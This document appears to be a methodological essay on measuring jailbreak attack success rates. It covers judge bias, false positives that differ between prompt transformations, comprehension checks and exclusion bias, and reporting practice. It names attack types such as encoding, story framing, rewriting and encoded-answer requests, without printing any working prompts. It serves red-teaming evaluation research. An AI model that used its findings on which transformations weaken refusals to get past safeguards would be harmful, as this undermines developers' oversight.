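Souly and colleagues designed their judge, StrongREJECT, to measure usefulness. A language model reads the base request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

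where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore always scores 0, and so does a cooperative answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

Calculating a success rate requires a cut-off score, and studies choose different ones. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts any score above 0 as a success and separately reports scores of 0.5 or more. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a fine-tuned version of the judge and requires a score above 0.5. A completely convincing answer with no specific information scores exactly 0.5, so it would pass both of the first paper's cut-offs but fail the second paper's.

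To compare judges with people, Souly and colleagues had five hired labelers rate each of 1,361 responses from 1 to 5. The responses came from four models and covered 60 requests and 17 jailbreaks. The researchers rescaled the median ratings to run from 0 to 1, then calculated each judge's bias, which is its average score minus the average human score. The bias was 0.484 for a judge that matched refusal phrases, 0.012 for StrongREJECT, and 0.013 for a HarmBench classifier fine-tuned to decide whether a response carries out a given harmful request.

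A bias near zero can partly come from errors that cancel out. StrongREJECT gave an average score of 0.039 to responses that people had rated completely harmless. The reported errors imply that these responses made up about three quarters of the sample and that StrongREJECT scored the rest about 0.07 too low. Both errors are small, but the bias would differ slightly between transformations that produce different shares of harmless responses.

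This comparison dates from 2024, and later tests of StrongREJECT gave conflicting results. When Wu and colleagues gave it 154 deliberately flawed answers from the research on strategic dishonesty, it labeled 95.5% of them successes. The researchers didn't verify that every answer was wrong, but the result is unsurprising because the rubric doesn't rate correctness. They also reordered the steps of ordinary how-to instructions so that the procedures could no longer work. This changed the label on only 1.5% of the 136 originals that StrongREJECT had counted as successes.

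*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) found the opposite problem in a test set of 330 responses. To build the set, the researchers applied 11 jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests, sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o mini and discarded responses with refusal phrases. They labeled a response successful if it showed an understanding of the request and gave a complete, clear answer on the topic. Only 73 of the 330 met this standard. Three annotators who independently labeled 100 of the responses agreed closely (κ = 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

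The reported accuracy, precision and recall are enough to work out the success rate each judge would have produced. The true rate was 22%.

| Judge | Accuracy | Real successes found | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0 of 73 | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 18 of 70 | 8% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 69 of 73 | 22% |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.3% | 62 of 73 | 35% |
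| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 72 of 73 | 92% |

StrongREJECT's percentages fit a total of 314 responses, so the rating model probably gave no usable score for the other 16. JailbreakRadar's rate is so high because its instructions allow incomplete or indirect help to count. JailMeter, which the researchers designed themselves, first extracts the parts of the response relevant to the base request and judges only those. The extraction seems to help, since the final judging step was 87.9% accurate when it was applied to the full responses instead.

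Mu tested StrongREJECT and found it 93.0% accurate on the same 330 responses and 89.5% accurate on another set of 400, which included refusals. JADES, a judge that divides the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets. JailMeter ranked below both JADES and StrongREJECT, even on the responses its own designers had collected.

The conflict probably comes mostly from the models that applied the rubric. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, while Mu used a model without the usual refusals, so that it wouldn't decline to grade harmful text. When Huang and colleagues switched to the more capable GPT-5.1, StrongREJECT identified none of the real successes. They think stronger models apply its strict criteria more strictly. Refusals to grade could also have contributed. A judge consists of a rubric, a model and a cut-off, and evidence that one combination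 works is only weak evidence that another does.

### How judge errors turn into an effect

A judge's successes are a mixture of real successes that it recognizes and failures that it mistakes for successes. For a study with one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

- $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]$ is the success rate the study would report on average.
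- $\alpha$ is the true success rate.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge labels as successes.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of plain requests get harmful help and that a transformation changes nothing, so $\alpha=0.2$ in both conditions. The judge recognizes 90% of real successes in both. It mislabels only 2% of the failures from plain prompts, which are mostly clear refusals, but 30% of the failures from transformed prompts, which are mostly rambling or off topic. The study would then report

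$$\text{plain: }0.9\times0.2+0.02\times0.8=19.6\%$$

$$\text{transformed: }0.9\times0.2+0.30\times0.8=42.0\%$$

The measured success rate more than doubles, although the true rate is unchanged. If each condition supplied half of the responses, the judge would still be correct about 85% of the time overall, which sounds respectable.

A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can correct the ASR just as they would a payload check result, by subtracting the FPR and dividing by $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$. Each condition needs its own error rates. Both estimates are 20% with the correct rates, but using an average FPR of 0.16 for both conditions would give 4.9% and 35.1%, a gap of 30 points. Correcting with an averaged FPR can therefore make the false effect larger than it was without correction.

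A judge that is equally accurate in every condition can still distort comparisons between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, which can happen if the judge misses more real successes on one system and accepts more failures on the other. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' test, StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were both about 80% accurate but would have reported success rates of 8% and 35%.

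Accuracy is especially uninformative when successes are rare. The Llama Guard method in that test labeled every response a failure and was still 77.9% accurate because 257 of the 330 responses were failures.

### Responses that judges misread

*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of response that judges mistake for successful jailbreaks. Some argue against the harmful request while appearing to carry it out, such as a supposed hate speech that condemns hate. Others start on the topic but drift away, give invented or wrong instructions, or are incoherent. Mei and colleagues think jailbreaks make these failures more common, partly by filling the prompt with irrelevant or unreadable text.

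In the BabyBLUE study, experts reviewed 200 responses and judged 90 harmful and 110 harmless. Phrase matching labeled 55 of the harmless responses as successes, the HarmBench classifier labeled 40, and BabyBLUE labeled 11. BabyBLUE starts with the HarmBench classifier and then runs further checks that can only reject a response, such as running code in an isolated environment or comparing chemistry answers with ones that experts wrote. The classifier missed 20 of the harmful responses, and the extra checks wrongly rejected only two more.

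Phrase matching counted 95 successes, close to the true 90, but only 40 of the 95 were real. Its false positives and missed successes nearly cancelled out, so a researcher who compared only the totals would have concluded that it worked well. Its total could be far from the true count under a transformation that produced a different mix of errors.

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that errors differ between transformations. They applied five attacks to 200 harmful requests and tested four models. Five graduate students judged the responses by majority vote. These are the success rates in percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

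| Transformation | People | Refusal phrases | GPT-4 judge | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model | 8.0 | 55.0 | 24.5 | 22.0 |
| Rewriting with a branching search | 10.5 | 63.5 | 22.5 | 20.5 |
| Story framing | 8.0 | 46.5 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Rewriting plus a template | 11.5 | 82.0 | 56.5 | 21.0 |
| Encoding as code | 6.5 | 90.5 | 50.0 | 9.0 |

Human raters found little difference between the attacks, but according to the GPT-4 judge, encoding worked about twice as well as simple rewriting. Encoding ranked first under phrase matching and last under human rating. StrongREJECT's success rate for encoding was fairly close to the human raters' figure, but its rates for the other four attacks were about twice theirs, so it would make encoding look weaker relative to the other attacks than it was.

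The error formula gives a sense of how uneven the GPT-4 judge was. If it recognized every real success, its false positive rate was about 18% for simple rewriting and 47% for encoding. If it missed some, both rates were higher, but the rate for rewriting can't have exceeded 27%. The 30% in the invented example is therefore realistic. (Six judges have exactly the same rates for simple rewriting on two of the other models, Vicuna and GPT-4o mini. This looks like a copying error, so those figures are best ignored.)

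Liu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to changes in the payload and to poor comprehension. The attack that combined rewriting with a template could turn a request about stealing sensitive information into one about ordinary theft, and weaker models couldn't decode encoded requests. In both cases the model may cooperate and write something that sounds harmful. Their judge compares each response with a reference that lists what a complete answer should contain. For rewriting plus a template on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the judge's success rate was 12.0% with the reference and 31.0% without it, compared with 11.5% from human evaluation.

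*A Coin Flip for Safety* examined a larger set of responses to 100 requests, from four open models under several attacks. People labeled 6,642 responses that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful, and agreed on only 1,437 (22%). Their instructions were to ignore technical errors and count any real attempt to comply, so even fewer would have counted as harmful under a stricter standard. One attack, which makes many attempts with small random changes to the text, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison and the lowest after correction for false positives.

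The paper's title comes from a test in which four other judges did only slightly better than chance. That test used only responses that StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful, in equal numbers of real and false successes. It left out clear refusals, which are easy to label, so the judges would do much better on an ordinary mixture of responses. The result still matters for jailbreak studies because their conclusions depend on these difficult cases. Adding more judges may not help, since for some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

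### What the judge should see

| The judge sees the response and | Risk |
|---|---|
| The transformed prompt | A good answer to a softened request looks like a success |
| The base request | A changed payload looks like a failed jailbreak, or a lenient judge overlooks the change |
| Both | The framing in the prompt may influence the verdict |

A judge that sees only the transformed prompt cannot detect a changed payload. If the transformation turns a request for help forging a signature into a question about how experts detect forgeries, a thorough answer to that question will still match the prompt the judge sees. The judge may also be unable to read an encoded prompt, or may follow the prompt's instructions instead of grading the response.

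It is better to judge answers against the base request, as StrongREJECT does. A lenient judge might accept the answer about detecting forgeries because it is about forgery. A strict judge would fail it, but readers might then mistake that failure for resistance by the model.

Showing the judge both prompts could help it explain why an answer misses the point, but it also exposes the judge to the text meant to mislead the model. For example, the judge might excuse missing details as part of the story when the prompt uses a role framing.

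Researchers can avoid most of these problems by judging the response against the base request alone and running the payload check separately. They can also test how much the framing affects the judge's labels by giving the judge the same responses with and without the transformed prompt and counting how many labels change. These are proposals, and the test would take few resources.

The judge must also be able to read the response. If the model replies in code or in another language, the researcher should decode or translate the reply first and keep the original, because translation can hide what happened, as with the translated requests that Nguyen and colleagues' phrase-matching judge counted as successful jailbreaks.

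### Checking the judge against people

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target system and jailbreak method. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defenses, compared its judges with human labels both with and without defenses in place. The HarmBench judge agreed most closely with the human labels in both settings. A jailbreak study would need to compare its judge with human labels on plain prompts and on every transformation.

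The researcher should randomly sample responses from each condition, including some that the judge labeled as failures. Raters should see the base request and the response, but not the transformation, the judge's verdict or the hypothesis. Complete blinding is often impossible, because a response in verse or computer code reveals the kind of prompt that produced it. Extracting the relevant passages, as JailMeter does, would hide some of these clues, but could also remove a warning or correction that changes what the answer means.

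Real successes may be rare, so a simple random sample might contain too few of them to estimate the TPR. It is more efficient to sample the judge's successes and failures separately. Let $v$ be the share of sampled successes that people confirm, and $w$ the share of sampled failures that people consider real successes. The estimated true rate is

$$\hat\alpha=\mathrm{ASR}\times v+(1-\mathrm{ASR})\times w$$

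In the invented example, the judge labels 42% of the transformed prompts as successes. People would confirm about 43% of those and find that about 3.4% of the judged failures were really successes, which gives $0.42\times0.43+0.58\times0.034\approx20\%$. If people labeled 100 judged successes and 100 judged failures, the human sample would contribute a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only the judge's successes, to save money, so its correction uses only the first term, which would give 18% here. That estimate would be further off for a transformation where the judge often misses real successes.

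Human labels can also be wrong, because few people can tell whether instructions for a dangerous chemical process would work. High agreement between raters doesn't solve this, since three people can agree that an answer looks complete and all miss an error that would make the process fail. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tells labelers to ignore technical accuracy, which makes the task manageable for hired labelers, but the resulting labels measure willingness to comply instead of usefulness.

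Souly and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. Ordinary labelers can check such answers, and publishing them creates little danger. But the most worrying requests are those that ordinary people can't answer from the internet, and a judge that performs well on the easier requests may not be reliable on these.

Correct reference answers reduce the expertise a rater needs. Mei and colleagues got their chemistry and biology answers from human experts. Liu and colleagues generated theirs with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their judge classified few failures as incorrect. The models may have rarely made factual mistakes, but the judge would have missed any mistake that also appeared in the reference answer. A reference can also lead a rater to reject a correct answer that uses a different method.

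A practical compromise would be to divide the work between ordinary raters and experts. Ordinary raters can decide whether a response addresses the base request and whether anything obvious is missing, which may be enough for a defamatory letter. For technical requests, experts could check only the responses that the raters passed, plus a small sample of the rest. The experts would need to review every condition in the same way, because checking only the responses to transformed prompts for errors would lower the success rate of those prompts relative to plain ones.

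## Should prompts that fail a check be left out of the success rate?

Suppose a comprehension check finds that a model couldn't read 40 of the 100 transformed prompts in a study. One reason to leave those 40 out of the success rate is that failing to comply with an unreadable request isn't evidence that the model was unwilling to help.

Psychologists have often removed people for similar reasons. Hauser and colleagues note that Oppenheimer and colleagues recommended excluding inattentive participants to increase an experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped people based on a check made after the treatment. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres,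 2018) reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that about a quarter had dropped cases based on something the treatment could have affected.

Both papers advise against excluding participants who fail a check. Whether someone passes is partly a result of the treatment, so removing those who fail may leave different kinds of people in the treated and untreated groups. *To be or not to be in the sample?*, a simulation study in accounting research, describes the same dispute between authors who want the extra statistical power and authors who worry about undoing the random assignment. In a jailbreak study, excluding prompts that fail could similarly leave different kinds of requests in the transformed and plain groups.

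### Three effects from one experiment

In this invented example, a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests, each in a plain and a transformed version. The model understands all the plain versions but only 60 of the transformed ones.

| Complied with | The 60 it understood when transformed | The other 40 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed | 30 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 30 (30%) |
| Plain | 18 (30%) | 2 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
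| Difference | +20 points | −5 points | +10 points |

The 40 requests differ from the 60 even in plain form, where the model rarely complies with them. Perhaps they are longer and more technical, which makes them harder to decode and also more likely to get a refusal. The researcher could report any of three effects:

- **30 points** is the gap between 50%, the success rate on the readable transformed prompts, and 20%, the success rate on all the plain ones. It doesn't measure the effect of the transformation on any set of requests. Ten of the 30 points arise because the model was more willing to help with these 60 requests to begin with.
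- **20 points** is the difference between the transformed and plain versions of the same 60 requests. It shows how much the transformation raises compliance when the model can read the result, which matters to a developer who wants to know whether safety training carries over to this format.
- **10 points** is the difference across all 100 requests. It shows what an attacker would gain, with this model, by sending the transformed versions instead of the plain ones. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect, because it includes every case assigned to the treatment, even those where the treatment didn't work as intended.

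The 10 points are a weighted average of the effects on the two groups, $0.6\times20+0.4\times(-5)=10$. The 20 points can't be used as a forecast for a future model that can read all 100 prompts, because the model might refuse the other 40 requests in any format.

### How dropping failures unbalances a comparison

An experiment by Montgomery and colleagues shows how badly this can go wrong. They showed more than a thousand people a short biography of a Colorado Supreme Court judge. For a random half, the biography also said that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible US Supreme Court nominee. The added information lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale.

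They then split the participants by how close they felt to the judge ideologically, which had been measured after the biography. The endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.257 points among those who felt close and lower it by 0.460 among the rest. Both results were highly significant, but neither was a valid estimate for a fixed group of people, because the endorsement made the judge seem more conservative and so changed who felt close. On a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, the people who felt close averaged 4.6 with the endorsement and 3.7 without it.

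Aronow and colleagues found that similar failure rates across conditions aren't enough to justify dropping failures, though researchers sometimes use them as a defense. They repeated a survey experiment about a US strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons lab, in which versions of a news article differed on how much more effective nuclear weapons would be than conventional ones. The original researchers had dropped anyone who misreported what the article concluded. In the new data, 6.4% failed this check with one version and 7.5% with another, but women made up 24.9% of the failures in the first group and 63.7% in the second.

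Excluding people who failed the check also changed Aronow and colleagues' findings. Support for a nuclear strike then rose steadily with the strike's advantage, whereas with everyone included, a moderate advantage produced about as much support as a large one. The people who failed had apparently mistaken the moderate advantage for a large one, so excluding them removed a real response to the article.

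A jailbreak study can run into the same problem when it compares two encodings. Suppose, adapting a proof by Aronow and colleagues, that there are 30 requests:

- 10 mild requests, which the model can read only in encoding B and complies with whenever it can read them.
- 10 severe requests, which it can read only in encoding A and refuses.
- 10 severe requests, which it can read in both encodings and refuses in both.

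The model can read 20 of the 30 requests in each encoding, but only 10 requests in both. On those 10, the success rate is 0% with both encodings, so they give no evidence that B is better at overcoming refusals. Among all 20 requests that the model can read in each encoding, the success rate is 0% for A and 50% for B. B is more useful to an attacker only because the model can read the mild requests in it.

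### The instrumental-variable estimate

Economists and political scientists have a standard way to estimate the effect on the cases that a treatment reached without dropping anyone. They take the effect on everyone and divide it by the share it reached:

$$\frac{0.30-0.20}{0.60}\approx0.167$$

This is called an instrumental-variable estimate, and in the example it is 16.7 points. If the transformation affects compliance only when the model understands the transformed prompt, the 40 unreadable prompts can't have contributed to the 10 extra successes. All 10 must come from the other 60 requests, and 10 out of 60 is 16.7%.

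This relies on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the transformation has no effect on requests the model can't read once they are transformed. The assumption is false in the example, because the model complied with 2 of those 40 requests in plain form and none after transformation. The transformation added 12 successes among the 60 readable requests, so the correct effect on them is $12/60$, or 20 percentage points.

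The error can be much larger. If the model had complied with 12 of the 40 requests in plain form, both overall success rates would be 30% and the estimated effect would be zero, even though the effect on the readable requests would still be 20 percentage points.

Aronow and colleagues recommend caution with this method, because a treatment can affect people who fail the check, and researchers can't tell directly from the data whether it did. In a jailbreak study, the assumption that it has no such effect will usually be false if the model sometimes complies with the plain requests, because making those requests unreadable prevents some of that compliance. This makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high, for example if a lenient judge counts answers to misread requests as successes.

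The instrumental-variable estimate is still useful when a published study gives only totals. Suppose a study reports that 20 of 100 plain requests succeeded, and that the model understood 60 of the transformed requests and complied with 30 of those, but not which requests these were. Anywhere from none to all of the 20 plain successes could be among the 60 understood requests, so the plain success rate on those 60 is between 0% and 33.3%. Their transformed success rate is 50%, so the effect on them is between 16.7 and 50 percentage points. The instrumental-variable estimate is 16.7 points, the bottom of this range, because its assumption requires all the plain successes to be among the 60.

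### A published case

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, reported success rates both for all prompts and for those that the model had apparently understood. They encoded harmful requests and, in some versions, also asked the model to encode its answer. These are the results for prompts sent as a single message:

| | All prompts | Prompts judged understood |
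|---|---|---|
| Encoded answer requested | 20.2% | 38.6% |
| Ordinary answer requested | 21.7% | 22.9% |

Asking for an encoded answer made almost no difference to the overall success rate, but among prompts the model understood, it was associated with a much higher rate. The gap was even wider when the request was spread over several messages (54.1% with an encoded answer, 26.7% without). Broomfield and colleagues conclude that encoded answers make jailbreaks more powerful when the model understands the request, and that the problem could grow as models get better at reading codes.

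They may be right, but the restricted rates probably cover quite different sets of prompts. If every successful prompt counted as understood, the models understood about 52% of the prompts that requested an encoded answer ($20.2/38.6$) and 95% of the others. If both versions also used the same requests, all the successes with ordinary answers could fall within that 52%, which would give a success rate of 41.5% on those requests ($21.7/52.3$). That is higher than 38.6%, so these totals don't rule out that asking for an encoded answer slightly *lowered* compliance on the requests the models understood. Comparing the two versions request by request would give a much clearer answer.

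### Testing the same request both ways

Reading one version of a news article affects how a person reads another, so researchers never observe whether the same person would have passed the check in both conditions. Aronow and colleagues could only calculate the highest and lowest possible averages among people who would always pass. The ranges for the different articles overlapped, so they were largely uninformative.

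With a language model, the researcher can send both versions of every request in separate conversations and see which requests the model understands in each form. The researcher in the example can therefore calculate the 20 points without an instrumental variable. To compare several encodings, the researcher should use only the requests that the model understands in all of them. If there are many encodings, few requests may be left, and those will probably be unusually simple.

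Leaving out prompts that fail a check solves the problem completely only if the model always responds to a prompt in the same way. Because of random sampling, a model may understand an encoded request in one run and misread it in the next. Suppose a model always understands 40 of 100 transformed prompts, understands another 40 half the time, and never understands the last 20. A single check will pass about 60 prompts, but about 20 of those will be ones the model understands only half the time. On the next run, the model will understand only about 50 of the 60.

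Using the check result from the same run as the answer avoids that error but brings back the original one. For example, the model may write out the decoded request in only some runs, which could make it more likely both to understand the request and to refuse it. The runs where it understood the request would then differ from the others in more than comprehension. The researcher can't match these runs to particular runs of the plain prompt, the way they can match requests.

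One solution, proposed here, is to run the check on each request several times in separate conversations. The researcher could keep the requests that the model understood in at least nine of ten checks, and then count every new run of those requests, including any that the model misreads. The result would apply to requests that the model can reliably read. It would leave out borderline requests, which may be numerous when the settings make the output very random. At such settings, Chouldechova and colleagues found that individual requests varied widely in how often they succeeded, and comprehension could vary in a similar way.

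When a study allows several attempts per request, the pass rate per attempt is more informative than whether the model understood the prompt at least once. If a model has a 10% chance of understanding a prompt on each independent attempt, it has a 93% chance of understanding it at least once in 25 attempts ($1-0.9^{25}$). A researcher who kept every request that the model had understood at least once would therefore exclude only about 7% of requests, even though the model misread the prompt in about 90% of attempts.

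### When the check is wrong

A comprehension check makes errors, as a judge does. Suppose that in the 60/40 example it passes 90% of the prompts that the model understood and 20% of those it didn't. It will pass 54 of the 60 and 8 of the 40, or 62 in total. If the errors are unrelated to compliance, about 27 of the 62 transformed prompts will succeed (44%), compared with 27% of the same requests in plain form. The estimated effect is then about 17 points instead of 20, because the 62 include 8 prompts that the model didn't understand.

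A researcher who knows these error rates can correct the pass rate in the same way as for a payload check, which in this example recovers the true share of 60%. The success rate among prompts that pass is harder to correct, because the check's error rates may differ between prompts that succeeded and prompts that failed.

This is a particular risk when the check uses the response, as in the study by Broomfield and colleagues. Their judge looked at whether the response showed that the model had understood and followed the instruction. A refusal that described the harmful activity could pass, but a curt refusal gives little evidence of whether the model understood. Suppose that in the 60/40 example such a judge passes all 30 successful responses, but treats 15 of the 30 refusals to requests that the model understood as misunderstandings. The success rate among the passes would be 30 out of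 45, or 67%, instead of 50%. A check in a separate conversation avoids this because it doesn't depend on the response.

The strictness of the check matters too. Suppose that it produces a score and the researcher has to choose a cut-off:

| Cut-off | Prompts that pass | Successes among them | Restricted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Medium | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Lenient | 80 | 30 | 37.5% |

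If prompts that fail the check are left out, a researcher who has already seen the results could choose the cut-off that makes the jailbreak look strongest or the model look safest, perhaps without realizing it. The success rate for all prompts is 30% whichever cut-off the researcher uses.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used classifiers trained on the activations of two guardrail models to test whether the models had represented the harmful content of encoded prompts. This measurement passed a conventional significance test for 17 of 19 encodings on one model and 12 on the other. After controls for prompt length and other problems, only 3 and 4 encodings remained, respectively.

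The most striking result from their first analysis did not hold up. One guard had appeared to recognize the harmful content in 77 of 100 encoded prompts without blocking any of them, but the model it was built from couldn't decode that encoding at all, so the classifier was probably responding to surface features of the prompts. A lenient comprehension check could similarly mislead a jailbreak researcher, by making a model that decoded none of the requests look like one that understood them all and refused.

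Zhang, Feng and colleagues tried several cut-offs and reported which counts depended on them. They also kept "unmeasured" separate from "not decoded", because when their classifier failed, that didn't show that the guard had failed to decode the prompt. A jailbreak study could likewise put unclear results in a third category and calculate how much they affect the success rate.

Suppose that in the 60/40 example the check clearly passes 50 requests, clearly fails 35 and leaves 15 unclear. The 50 clear passes succeeded 27 times when transformed and 15 times in plain form, a gain of 12. Of the 15 unclear requests, 2 succeeded only when transformed, 2 succeeded only in plain form, and 11 had the same result in both forms. The estimated effect is largest if the only unclear requests the model understood were the 2 that succeeded only when transformed, which gives $14/52$, or 27 points. It is smallest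 if the model understood all the unclear requests except those 2, which gives $10/63$, or 16 points. The effect on the requests that the model understood is therefore between 16 and 27 points, if the check's clear results are correct.

### What this means for the jailbreak tax

The jailbreak tax compares a model's normal accuracy on all the questions with its accuracy on only the questions it answered through a jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues left out the unanswered questions to measure the quality of the answers separately from the jailbreak's ability to get them. That is a reasonable aim, but the two accuracies in their formula cover different questions, which is the same flaw as in the 30-point comparison.

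Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right. With a jailbreak, it answers only 50 and gets 40 of them right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is 80% both times, so the tax is zero. But if those 50 were mostly easy questions, the original model may have got 48 of them right. Accuracy on the same questions would then fall from 96% to 80%, a tax of about 17%. Across all 100 questions, correct answers fall from 80 to 40.

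The difference is small for jailbreaks that nearly always get an answer, such as the two rewriting attacks that succeeded more than 99% of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It could matter more for the many-example jailbreak on Llama 3.1 70B. When instructions made the model refuse, this jailbreak largely preserved accuracy on biology questions, but it got answers to fewer than 20% of the 1,000 questions. The original model can answer every question, so researchers could easily recalculate its accuracy on only the questions that the jailbreak got answers to.

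Nikolić and colleagues avoided this flaw when they filtered their reworded mathematics problems, because they applied the filter before any jailbreak and every jailbreak then faced the same problems. Aronow and colleagues consider it safe to exclude people who fail an attention check given before the treatment, though the results then apply only to people who can pass it. Jailbreak researchers can also safely remove base requests that aren't harmful or that the model can't understand in plain form, if they do so before the transformation.

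### What to report

A jailbreak study should report these figures together for each transformation:

- The full success rate on every request, for both the transformed and plain versions.
- The share of prompts that passed each check, with unclear results listed separately.
- The restricted success rate on requests that passed, for both the transformed and plain versions of those same requests.

Researchers should report the full rate first, since it is the only success rate that doesn't depend on the checks. They should keep prompts that fail the payload check in its total and count an answer to a softened request as a failure, as the formula in *DARWIN* does. If they instead rewrite failed prompts until they pass, the treatment becomes the transformation plus the rewriting, and researchers should describe it that way.

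Before looking at the success rates, the researcher should write down how the check works, what counts as a pass, how many times to run it, and what to do with unclear results. This matters most for the restricted rate, because each of these choices can change it.

A rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one. Zhang, Feng and colleagues at first counted a request as decoded only if the output matched the original exactly, but later found that this rejected many genuine decodings. Because they had saved the outputs and raw scores, they could apply a better rule without running the model again. Researchers who change a rule this way should report the results under both rules and explain the change.

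Publishing the results for each request would also let readers make these comparisons themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the data earlier researchers had saved weren't detailed enough to reanalyze.
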